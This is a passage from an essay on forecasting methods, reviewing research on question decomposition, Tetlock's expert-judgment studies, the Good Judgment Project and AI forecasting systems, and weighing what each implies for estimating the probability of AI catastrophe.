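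How the parts are combined can matter as much as the split itself. For *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people in Spain in April 2019 whether Theresa May, then British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. The participants first gave a direct probability for each action. They then estimated how likely the person was to succeed if he or she acted, and the lowest chance of success at which that person would take the risk.

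Suppose a participant thought that May had an 80 percent chance of winning an election and would call one if her chance was at least 50 percent. A rule that assumes she is perfectly rational gives a 100 percent probability that she calls it. Another rule divides the first number by the sum of the two and gives 62 percent. The logit rule, which economists use to model choices, gives 57 percent. The researchers compared four such rules with the direct forecasts. The rule that assumed perfect rationality had worse Brier scores than direct judgment, and the other three had better ones.

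Moving forecasts towards 50 percent, rather than decomposition, could explain the three successes. The logit rule, as the researchers applied it, can only produce probabilities between about 27 and 73 percent, whatever the participant says, so it prevents confident forecasts, both wrong and right. This would help weaker forecasters and harm the best ones, which is close to what Gomez and colleagues observed with the successful rules. About half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. The researchers didn't test simply moving the direct forecasts towards 50 percent, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from thinking about May's situation. It also covered only three events, so the 96 people's forecasts don't amount to 288 separate tests.

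The study has one result that does not depend on a formula. After estimating the parts, participants gave a direct probability again. Most kept their first answer, but those who changed it improved their Brier scores by 0.05 on average. Perhaps the exercise improved their intuition, as Hickman suggests practice with models can. But the study had no control group that reconsidered the question without estimating the parts, so a second look alone might have improved the scores as much.

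### What carries over to AI risk

The experiments got different results mainly because they tested decomposition under different conditions. Decomposition helped most when direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or a hundred and people knew much more about the parts than about the whole. It also helped when the arithmetic averaged out random errors in probabilities. It made little difference when people could judge the whole just as accurately as the parts, and it made estimates worse when they knew as little about the parts as about the whole.

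There is also less evidence for decomposition than its reputation suggests. *Judgmental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 25 years of research on forecasts that rely on judgment. It reported that only a few studies had compared decomposition with a control group making holistic forecasts, in a passage quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. In one of these studies, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. In another, people did better when they estimated the effect of each special event separately rather than the combined effect of several at once.

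The reviewers write that many other proposals rested on "an act of faith" that splitting a task must improve accuracy, or on the fact that splitting leaves an audit trail. An audit trail is a reason to value decomposition under the checking claim, but it isn't evidence that decomposition improves accuracy. The reviewers also cite a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or when there are so many parts that people get tired.

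*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* adds that splitting up a series of past figures has little in common with multiplying probabilities to forecast whether something will happen. It proposes a direct test in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly assigned to decompose it or not, and together complete 70 forecasts in under six hours. The study would be small, but it would be closer to what AI forecasters do than an experiment about tobacco is.

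Estimates of AI risk easily meet the condition of uncertainty, but it is less clear whether they involve extreme values. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small probabilities could count as extreme, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, about one in 100 million. If the true risk from AI were that small, a direct guess of 10 percent would be too high by a factor of ten million, and decomposition might help a great deal. If the true risk is 10 percent, a direct guess can be at most ten times too high, so decomposition has fewer enormous errors to remove.

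The condition that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole is harder to meet. A student who had no idea how much tobacco the country grew had still seen people smoke, and could guess how many cigarettes a smoker got through in a day. Nobody has seen an AI system try to take power from humanity, so a forecaster who estimates its chance of success has little more to go on than one who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly. Other parts are easier to estimate. Records of how fast computing power has grown, for example, help with the question of when powerful AI will arrive. A model of AI timelines may therefore benefit more from decomposition than a model of catastrophe, even if the same person builds both.

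Errors in the parts are also likely to be correlated, because they come from the same person. Someone who underestimates how well companies and governments handle danger will probably overestimate the chances that they build unsafe AI, that it gets out of control and that nobody stops it. Conditional probabilities do not remove this problem, because they account for links between the events, not links between the forecaster's mistakes. If six inputs are each off by a factor of 1.2, their product is typically off by a factor of 1.6 when the errors are independent and by a factor of 3 when they all go the same way.

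A risk modeller could check some of this before relying on a breakdown. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial with about 20 people, and using their direct estimates if these vary less than their estimates of the parts and the recombined answers. For AI risk, such a trial would show whether informed people agree more about the steps than about the total, but not whether they are right, since 20 people who have read the same arguments may all make the same mistake.

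## Foxes and hedgehogs: what Tetlock's study of experts shows

Experiments on decomposition give people a method and measure how it changes their answers. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) instead looked for traits that accurate experts shared, so it bears mainly on the selection claim. People usually cite the book in favour of open-minded, many-sided thinking, but it also contains strong evidence for statistical models and a warning for anyone who lists the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

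### How Tetlock scored the experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They had more than 12 years of experience on average. He began in the mid-1980s and could score most of the forecasts by 2003. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that he had to promise these wary professionals anonymity, and that there were no public winners or losers.

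A typical question had three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a probability of 70 percent. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead. The experts answered some questions inside their specialty and some outside it.

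Published figures for the study's size differ. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock's own articles give about 29,000 or, in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) calls the 82,361 "probability estimates", and an expert who answers a question with three possible outcomes gives three of them. Dividing by three gives about 27,500, so "roughly 28,000 forecasts" is the better description.

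Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination, then compared them with several mechanical rules. The crudest rule, nicknamed the dart-throwing chimp, gives every outcome the same probability. The average expert beat it only slightly. Experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events experts called 90 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Education, years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference, and better-known experts did slightly worse.

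### Foxes, hedgehogs and formulas

Thinking style was the trait that best predicted accuracy. Tetlock took the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from an ancient Greek line saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, Tetlock describes foxes as people who draw on many traditions and accept ambiguity, and hedgehogs as people who work within one tradition and "reach for formulaic solutions to ill-defined problems".

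Tetlock used a questionnaire about thinking style to place each expert on a scale from hedgehog to fox. Among other differences, foxes have less need for closure, psychologists' term for wanting a definite answer and disliking open questions. Because the questionnaire relied on experts' descriptions of their own thinking, an expert could be classed as a fox without showing how she reached any of her forecasts.

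Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination than hedgehogs. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores from the book on a measure of accuracy where higher is better and the average expert gets zero:

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
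| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Frequencies from the whole period, future included | 0.00 |
| Dart-throwing chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, restrictive version | −0.025 |
| Recent frequencies, expansive version | −0.045 |

Part of the foxes' advantage came from how they handled mistakes. Tetlock used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how far experts should have changed their minds once outcomes were known. According to Steve LeCompte's review of the book, foxes who had been wrong moved 59 percent of the required distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. If the theorem required a fall in confidence from 80 to 50 percent, a typical fox would drop to about 62 and a typical hedgehog to about 74. Among experts who had been right, hedgehogs moved 80 percent of the distance and foxes 60. Foxes therefore moved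 about the same share of the distance whether they had been right or wrong, while hedgehogs moved about four times as large a share when they had been right.

Foxes forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse, and their long-range forecasts inside their specialty were especially weak. This is probably because hedgehogs predict too much change, and knowing a subject well helps them find more facts to support the change their theory predicts. Experts with a high need for closure were also especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on long-range forecasts inside their specialty.

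This should worry people who forecast AI risk, since many of them are specialists with strong theories who look decades ahead. But "long-range" in the main study meant only a few years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored a small set of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The researchers had no thinking-style scores for these forecasters, so the results can't show whether foxes keep their lead over 25 years.

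The table also shows, though people quote this less often, that foxes lost to simple extrapolation, which assumes that each country's recent trend will continue. The best statistical models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, beat the foxes by 0.055, more than the 0.04 gap between foxes and hedgehogs. These models explained 47 percent of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters could explain about 20 percent. Gardner and Tetlock write that the models beat "all comers". If the book is evidence for many-sided judgment, it is also evidence for formal models, which have a similar record in medicine and psychology.

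The models that beat the experts had plenty of data, because governments have published figures on growth and inflation for decades. Hickman's six-step estimate of AI risk has no such data behind it. The closest counterpart in AI to the winning models is a trend fitted to past results, such as METR's trend in time horizons. Extrapolation is of little use for predicting catastrophe itself, because it will predict no catastrophe every year until one happens. Gardner and Tetlock give a similar warning about sophisticated models, citing Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that relied on them and collapsed in 1998.

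The result also doesn't favour elaborate models over simple ones. The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, observes that large models of an economy's structure predict no better than simple correlations. The economy suffers so many unpredictable shocks that knowing some of the causal links doesn't help. A detailed simulation of AI progress could have the same weakness, and Tetlock's results give no reason to expect it to predict better than a line fitted to past data.

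### When imagining more futures makes forecasts worse

Tetlock also tested an exercise that consultants recommend for opening people's minds, in which experts imagine many ways the future could unfold. In one version, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, experts first estimated how likely Canada was to break up. They then gave a probability to each of a set of more detailed scenarios, which combined election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony.

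Only one of the scenarios could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. They did for the simple question. Collins reports that for the detailed scenarios they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theories. Foxes took them seriously, which is normally one of their strengths, and found something plausible in each.

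Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains why this happens. It holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description calls to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, and people judge the probability of A rather than B as

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Splitting a description into specific cases usually increases its total support, because the details remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make them easier to imagine.

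Suppose "Canada breaks up" has a support of 2 and "Canada stays together" has a support of 8. The judged probability of a break-up is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 percent. Suppose someone then splits the break-up into four scenarios and considers each separately, giving each a support of 1. If "everything else" still has a support of 8, each scenario gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11 percent. The four add up to 44 percent, more than twice the original figure, without any new information about Canada. Adding the 80 percent for staying together brings the total to 124 percent.

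Making the numbers add up to 100 percent doesn't undo the effect. Scaling 44 and 80 down proportionally gives about 36 and 64 percent, so the chance of a break-up is still well above 20 percent. Tetlock's experts had to make their probabilities add up to 1 at the end of the exercise. Hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the numbers they had given the scenarios, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, but it counts against the cause claim for this kind of model, because the better forecasters got worse when they split the future into scenarios.

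A list of paths to AI catastrophe has the same structure. An analyst might include an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by AI systems, a war that AI starts by accident, and a gradual loss of human control. Suppose she lists ten paths, no two of which can occur together, and each has a 1 percent chance, so the total risk is 10 percent. If imagining each path in detail adds two percentage points to her estimate of its chance, her total will be 30 percent. Something similar may have happened when Hickman listed the ways Xi Jinping could lose his post and put the risk far higher than other forecasters did.

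The bias can also make people too optimistic. An analyst who lists ten ways to avert a catastrophe, such as better safety research, new laws or a minor accident that frightens governments into acting, will probably overestimate the chance that one of them works. Tetlock's experts inflated the probability of change scenarios more than that of status quo scenarios, so lists of disasters may be more prone to the bias. But the estimate still depends heavily on which side the analyst lists in detail.

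As a precaution, an analyst can write down a holistic estimate before making the list, then describe the good outcomes in as much detail as the bad ones and check whether the probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. If the list gives a higher risk than the holistic estimate, she has to decide why. Vivid details may have swayed her, or she may have remembered a real danger that her first estimate left out.

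### Objections to the study

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions made experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he points out that Tetlock kept only questions that passed a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, which removed the questions on which experts agree and would have done best. Caplan adds in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007) that the answer options improved the chimp's score, because Tetlock had already divided the possibilities into sensible ranges. Without those ranges, a random guess might have been growth of a million percent. The only ordinary people in the comparison, psychology students at Berkeley, did much worse than the experts and worse than the chimp.

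Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues accept part of Caplan's objection. They say that reviewers keen to expose false expertise "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed", and that Tetlock's book did not show that experts were no better than chimps. The objection applies less to the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because both faced the same kinds of questions. It also matters less for AI catastrophe, which is the kind of controversial question Tetlock kept in his study. But his results are a poor reason to distrust AI researchers on technical points they regard as settled.

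Cochrane defends the hedgehogs on different grounds. Tetlock mostly asked what would happen, whereas economists usually try to predict what would happen if a government adopted some policy. Cochrane thinks people make better conditional forecasts of this kind when they stick to a few principles and ignore distracting detail. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagnation with rising prices. Friedman was right, and he had reasoned from one simple theory and ignored the big computer models of the time.

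This objection matters for AI risk because five of Hickman's six inputs are conditional forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock reply in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that Cochrane could be right but that his claim is very hard to test. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, so a forecaster who turns out wrong can say the condition was never met. Gardner and Tetlock also doubt the claim, because experts are no better at predicting policy changes than the usual consequences of those changes, and become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events.

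Their point about policy changes doesn't quite answer Cochrane, because someone can know what a tax will do without knowing whether parliament will pass it. Robin Hanson, another economist in the exchange, suggests a fairer test, which is to collect many conditional forecasts and score only those whose conditions come true. If one condition in five comes true, researchers need five times as many forecasts to get the same number of scores. The method would work for many questions about AI policy, but not yet for the chance that an AI system succeeds in taking power from humanity once it tries, because there are no cases to score.

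Gardner and Tetlock find another defence of hedgehogs more plausible, that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct predictions of surprising events. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), a summary of a talk by Tetlock, gives the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as examples. But similarly bold predictions of a global depression and of a nuclear attack by a developing country failed. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, but no reasonable amount made up for those that didn't. A government might still want to hear from people who raise many false alarms if a missed catastrophe would be far worse than a wasted precaution. That would be a reason to prepare for the events they fear, but not to adopt their probabilities.

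Hedgehogs are also more useful in groups. The average of their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs. This is because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly cancelled out. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. For AI risk, this works only if the hedgehogs have different big ideas.

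### Are modellers foxes?

Tetlock distinguishes foxes from hedgehogs by how many ideas they draw on and how readily they change their minds. People who build models of AI risk use probabilities and have to consider several factors, but that isn't enough to infer that they are foxes and therefore probably good forecasters. Gardner and Tetlock describe hedgehogs as people who tend to use one analytical tool in many domains, and a model can be that tool. An analyst who spends two years on one elaborate simulation and applies it to every question has the habits of a hedgehog, even if the simulation has fifty inputs.

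A fox may never write a model down. Gardner and Tetlock noticed that foxes' explanations were full of words like "however" and "although", while hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover". These verbal habits don't require a model. An expert could weigh six conflicting considerations and settle on 30 percent without using a spreadsheet.

Tetlock's study shows that foxes beat hedgehogs and that some formulas beat both. It doesn't show whether experts who build models beat experts who don't, because it didn't compare explicit reasoning with tacit reasoning. The experts were answering a survey, and Collins thinks they probably gave many answers off the top of their heads. The researchers supplied the formal models as benchmarks. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that later forecasting tournaments also linked accuracy to open-mindedness, but open-mindedness isn't the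 same as modelling.

Some people are drawn to models for hedgehog-like reasons. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes how its writer took a version of the test, tried to correct for knowing which answer was better, and still came out as a weak hedgehog. The post attributes this to liking the idea of one "magic tool" that would cut through the complexity of human affairs, and gives the statistical models that did best in Tetlock's study as a possible example.

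The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita deliberately combines the two styles. He asks many specialists who wants to influence a decision, what each party wants, how much it cares, how flexible it is and how much power it has, but he doesn't ask them what will happen. He then enters their answers into a model based on game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on one another's choices. He says he acts like a fox when he gathers the information and like a hedgehog when he runs the model. Others say such methods are right about 90 percent of the time.

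Gardner and Tetlock thought he might be right, but wanted to know which part of the procedure was responsible. The model has to beat a simple average of the specialists' forecasts. Beating most of the specialists individually isn't enough, because that average often does so too, outperforming 80 percent of them. Researchers could apply this test to AI risk models that rely on expert elicitation, using questions about AI that will have answers within a year or two. They would ask the experts for the final probability as well as the inputs, then check whether the model's results were more accurate than the average of the experts' direct forecasts.

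## Forecasting tournaments: what accurate forecasters do

Tetlock's survey of experts could show who forecast well, but not what would make someone forecast better. His next large study, the Good Judgment Project, could test both because he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers randomly assigned people to different kinds of training and teamwork. The project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran for university teams from 2011 to 2015.

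### How the project worked

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They then chose which of 199 questions to answer, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers at any time. The researchers averaged each person's Brier score over days and questions. They used Brier's original formula, which doubles the scores, so the scores quoted here are half those in the paper.

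In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three training options with three ways of working. Some people got no training. Others got about 45 minutes of "probability training", which taught them to look for comparison classes (sets of similar past cases that supply a base rate), average the estimates of models, polls and experts, and watch for overconfidence. The rest got "scenario training", which taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and keep the probabilities of competing outcomes from adding up to more than 100 percent. People worked alone, worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, or discussed the questions in online teams.

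After the first year, the researchers selected the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters (60 people), called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. They repeated this selection in later years.

### How much each change helped

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compared the groups' forecasts 30 days before each answer became known. Probability training improved the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19 among people who worked alone, and from 0.18 to 0.16 in teams. Working in a team improved it from 0.22 to 0.18 among untrained people, and from 0.19 to 0.14 among trained ones. The starting scores vary because the comparisons cover different sets of questions. People were randomly assigned to the groups, so it is reasonable to credit the training and the teams with these gains. However, each intervention had several parts. Team members, for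 instance, also learned how to criticise one another's forecasts constructively.

Superforecasters scored 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary trained teams on the same questions. This is the largest gap, but it did not come from a randomized experiment. The researchers chose superforecasters for their accuracy, then gave them excellent teammates and a flattering title. To separate the effect of talent from that of teamwork, the researchers would have had to leave some of the best forecasters in ordinary teams.

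Luck alone can't explain the gap. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that superforecasters as a group did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years. About 70 percent of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the project for lessons about forecasting AI. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

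Trained teams' advantage is visible only over many questions, and good methods could still lose on a single one. For one question, forecasters had to predict whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the base rate for a period of that length, and went lower as the deadline approached. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on the question (0.72) than untrained people working alone (0.66).

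### Did breaking questions into parts help?

Superforecasters have a reputation for decomposing questions into smaller parts. *Inside a Superforecaster’s Toolbox*, published by the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, presents this as their first step on a hard question. Tetlock also recommends it in his book on superforecasters. AI Impacts finds it hard to tell how much of his advice comes from data and how much from his interviews with superforecasters.

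Even if every superforecaster breaks questions into parts, that wouldn't show that the habit makes them accurate. Superforecasters also score higher on intelligence tests, know more about politics, revise their forecasts more often and have better teammates, and any of these could explain their accuracy. Ordinary forecasters might break up questions just as often, in which case the habit wouldn't distinguish the two groups. Testing whether the habit improves accuracy would require assigning it at random, which the project never did.

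Scenario training came closest to such a test because it included decision trees. In the first week of a question, people who worked alone scored 0.22 without training, 0.205 with scenario training and 0.20 with probability training (lower is better). Over the whole year, both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. This is mild support for decomposition, but the decision trees came with warnings against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Tetlock's foxes made those mistakes when they imagined the break-up of Canada, so the warnings may explain most of the improvement from scenario training.

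In the tournament's last year, trained forecasters could label each written explanation of a forecast with the principles they had used, including one for mathematical and statistical models. AI Impacts reports that the only principle significantly linked to better forecasts was the use of comparison classes. Explanations labelled as using models accompanied more accurate forecasts than explanations with no label, but this link was not significant when all the principles were analysed together. The labels also relied on forecasters' own accounts of their reasoning.

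Karvetski and colleagues avoided that problem by using software to analyse forecasters' rationales. Top forecasters referred to more comparison classes and showed more "dialectical complexity", meaning they considered conflicting points of view and tried to reconcile them. Training and teamwork moved other people's rationales in the same direction. A comparison class is a very small explicit model, since the forecaster uses it to turn a count of past cases into a probability that someone else can check. It needs no chain of steps, but a comparison class for an AI takeover is hard to find.

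### What else predicted accuracy

Tetlock and his colleagues looked for predictors of accuracy among 743 people who took part in both of the first two years, leaving out the superforecasters. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, so a negative correlation means that people who were higher on that predictor tended to be more accurate.

| Predictor | Correlation with Brier score |
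|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Intelligence tests, combined | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge, combined | −0.22 |
| Probability training | −0.17 |
| Active open-mindedness | −0.10 |

The number of forecasts accounts on its own for about 24 percent of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation). Open-mindedness, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire about willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, accounts for about 1 percent. People's ratings of themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict accuracy. These results support fox-like thinking less strongly than Tetlock's earlier study did, although most of these volunteers were already very open-minded, so there was less variation to detect.

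Forecasters who updated more often were more accurate, but someone who returns to a question every week can use news that came out after a one-time forecaster answered. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, while the other links remained strong. Frequent updating therefore keeps a forecast current but isn't a sign that the person's initial judgment was better. The study counted updates without measuring their size. Tetlock advises making many small changes and an occasional large one.

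An explicit model can make updating easier, because a forecaster who learns something new can change one input and recalculate. But a forecaster who published a probability tree in 2022 and never revised it has no such advantage over one who still relies on a gut feeling from the same year.

### Less noise rather than more information

Satopää and colleagues wanted to know why training, teamwork and selection worked, so they separated three things that affect accuracy. Bias is error in a consistent direction, information is the useful evidence a forecaster picks up, and noise is variation in forecasts unrelated to the outcome.

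They illustrate these with forecasts of the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster with no information should always say 25 percent, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0 percent after tails and 50 percent after heads, and her expected score improves to 0.125. Another forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. He also says 0 percent or 50 percent equally often, but his expected score is 0.25, worse than if he had seen nothing. A biased forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time always says 36 percent, and his expected score is about 0.20.

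For real events, the researchers imagine a quantity Z\*, the sum of all the evidence for and against the event, which happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is Z. With Z\* scaled to have a variance of 1, the definitions are

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The covariance measures how closely the forecaster's reading follows the truth, and noise is the remaining variation. Researchers can't observe Z or Z\* directly, but they can estimate the three quantities from many people's forecasts of many events. The next table shows how much each contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score.

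| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Training teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |

Noise reduction accounts for more than four fifths of the gain from training and about half of the gain from teamwork and selection. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce biases and had thought of superforecasters as people who notice subtle clues. Superforecasters had more information than anyone else, but this contributed less to their lead than their lower noise did. The researchers acknowledge that their noise term could include systematic errors that the model doesn't represent, though the model performed well on simulated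 data.

Explicit models could help by making forecasts less noisy. A person's gut feeling about AI risk may change with her mood or the last article she read, while a formula gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. But she still has to choose the inputs, and those can be noisy too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging a crowd's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging ten people's unexplained guesses may therefore provide much of the consistency that a model would, with less work.

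Neither remedy removes a mistake that everyone shares. The method of Satopää and colleagues requires outcomes from many events, so researchers can't use it to measure how serious this problem is for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### An experiment with AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to serve as subjects in such experiments. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In an early 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, a lead that was not statistically significant. It had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some comparisons use questions anyone can answer from sports or climate records, and that the AI systems may be copying prices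 from prediction markets.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, used such systems to test something close to decomposition. They used 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug. For each question, an AI system wrote three to five subquestions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question, once with this material and once without it.

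The extra material improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. To see how much this depended on the particular questions, the researchers randomly resampled their results 10,000 times, and the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4 percent of the resamples. This is fairly strong evidence that the whole procedure helped, though it falls just short of the usual 95 percent standard.

The experiment is weaker evidence for decomposition. The forecasts with subquestions used more research, which might have helped just as much without the subquestions. The system also gathered most of this extra research on 23 October, two days after the research on the main questions, so it may have included more recent news. Finally, Gemini combined the subforecasts by judgment rather than with a formula, so the experiment did not test whether multiplying or averaging them gives a more accurate forecast.

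The subquestions made the probabilities more realistic overall but didn't make the system better at telling which events would happen. The part of the Brier score that measures poor calibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the part that measures discrimination, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083. Moving all the forecasts towards more typical values might have had a similar effect.

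A better test would give both versions the same research, collected at the same time, and ask only one to split the question into parts. A third version could calculate its answer from the parts. This test is easier to run with AI systems than with people, because the same system can answer a question repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models which subquestions would divide their own repeated forecasts of the same event, then compared those predictions with the points on which the forecasts actually differed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists did. For a question about whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model expected its forecasts to differ over whether the company kept enough cash and credit, but they also differed over matters such as a rival's recent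 bankruptcy. For basketball games, the predictions failed even though the model had read the scouting reports that the forecasts relied on. If human forecasters have the same difficulty, a breakdown written in advance may leave out the considerations that matter most to the person who writes it.

### From short questions to AI risk

Most tournament questions are about whether one event will happen within a year. A tree like Hickman's requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance that AI systems succeed in taking power if some of them try. The Good Judgment Project included some conditional questions. For one, forecasters estimated the chance that North Korea would carry out a nuclear test by March 2014 if a United Nations committee first added names to its sanctions list, and the chance if it did not. Tetlock and his colleagues found that people who forecast well on one type of question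 tended to do well on the others, so the skill probably carries over to questions with a single condition and a near deadline. But to estimate the last step of a six-step tree, forecasters have to imagine a world in which five unusual things have already happened.

Alexander reports that, about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that AI systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters, and the institute is preparing a new test. AI systems that match superforecasters on ordinary questions therefore can't yet be trusted to fill in a risk tree.

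Alexander also distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. If the economy is bad after a Democratic victory, it may have already been bad and helped the Democrats win, rather than become bad because of what they did. Multiplying the steps of a risk tree requires only conditional probabilities, but a government that wants to know whether a safety law would reduce the risk needs a causal answer. Researchers at the institute are studying the difference with a computer strategy game, because they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

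The time horizon is a larger problem. A forecast about 2070 covers a period more than 150 times as long as the average question in the project's first two years. AI Impacts notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead and much less so after five or ten. It still recommends imitating the best forecasters, because people who were accurate on one subject tended to be accurate on others, which suggests a general skill. But those people could learn from their scores on dozens of questions a year, which isn't possible with forecasts of AI catastrophe.

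Some of what they learned may also be specific to world politics. In the data Satopää and colleagues analysed, the status quo held on about four questions out of five. Most groups gave change too high a probability, so becoming more sceptical of dramatic predictions would have improved their scores. In AI, the same scepticism can make forecasts worse. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

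## Carlsmith's multiplied premises and the multiple-stage fallacy

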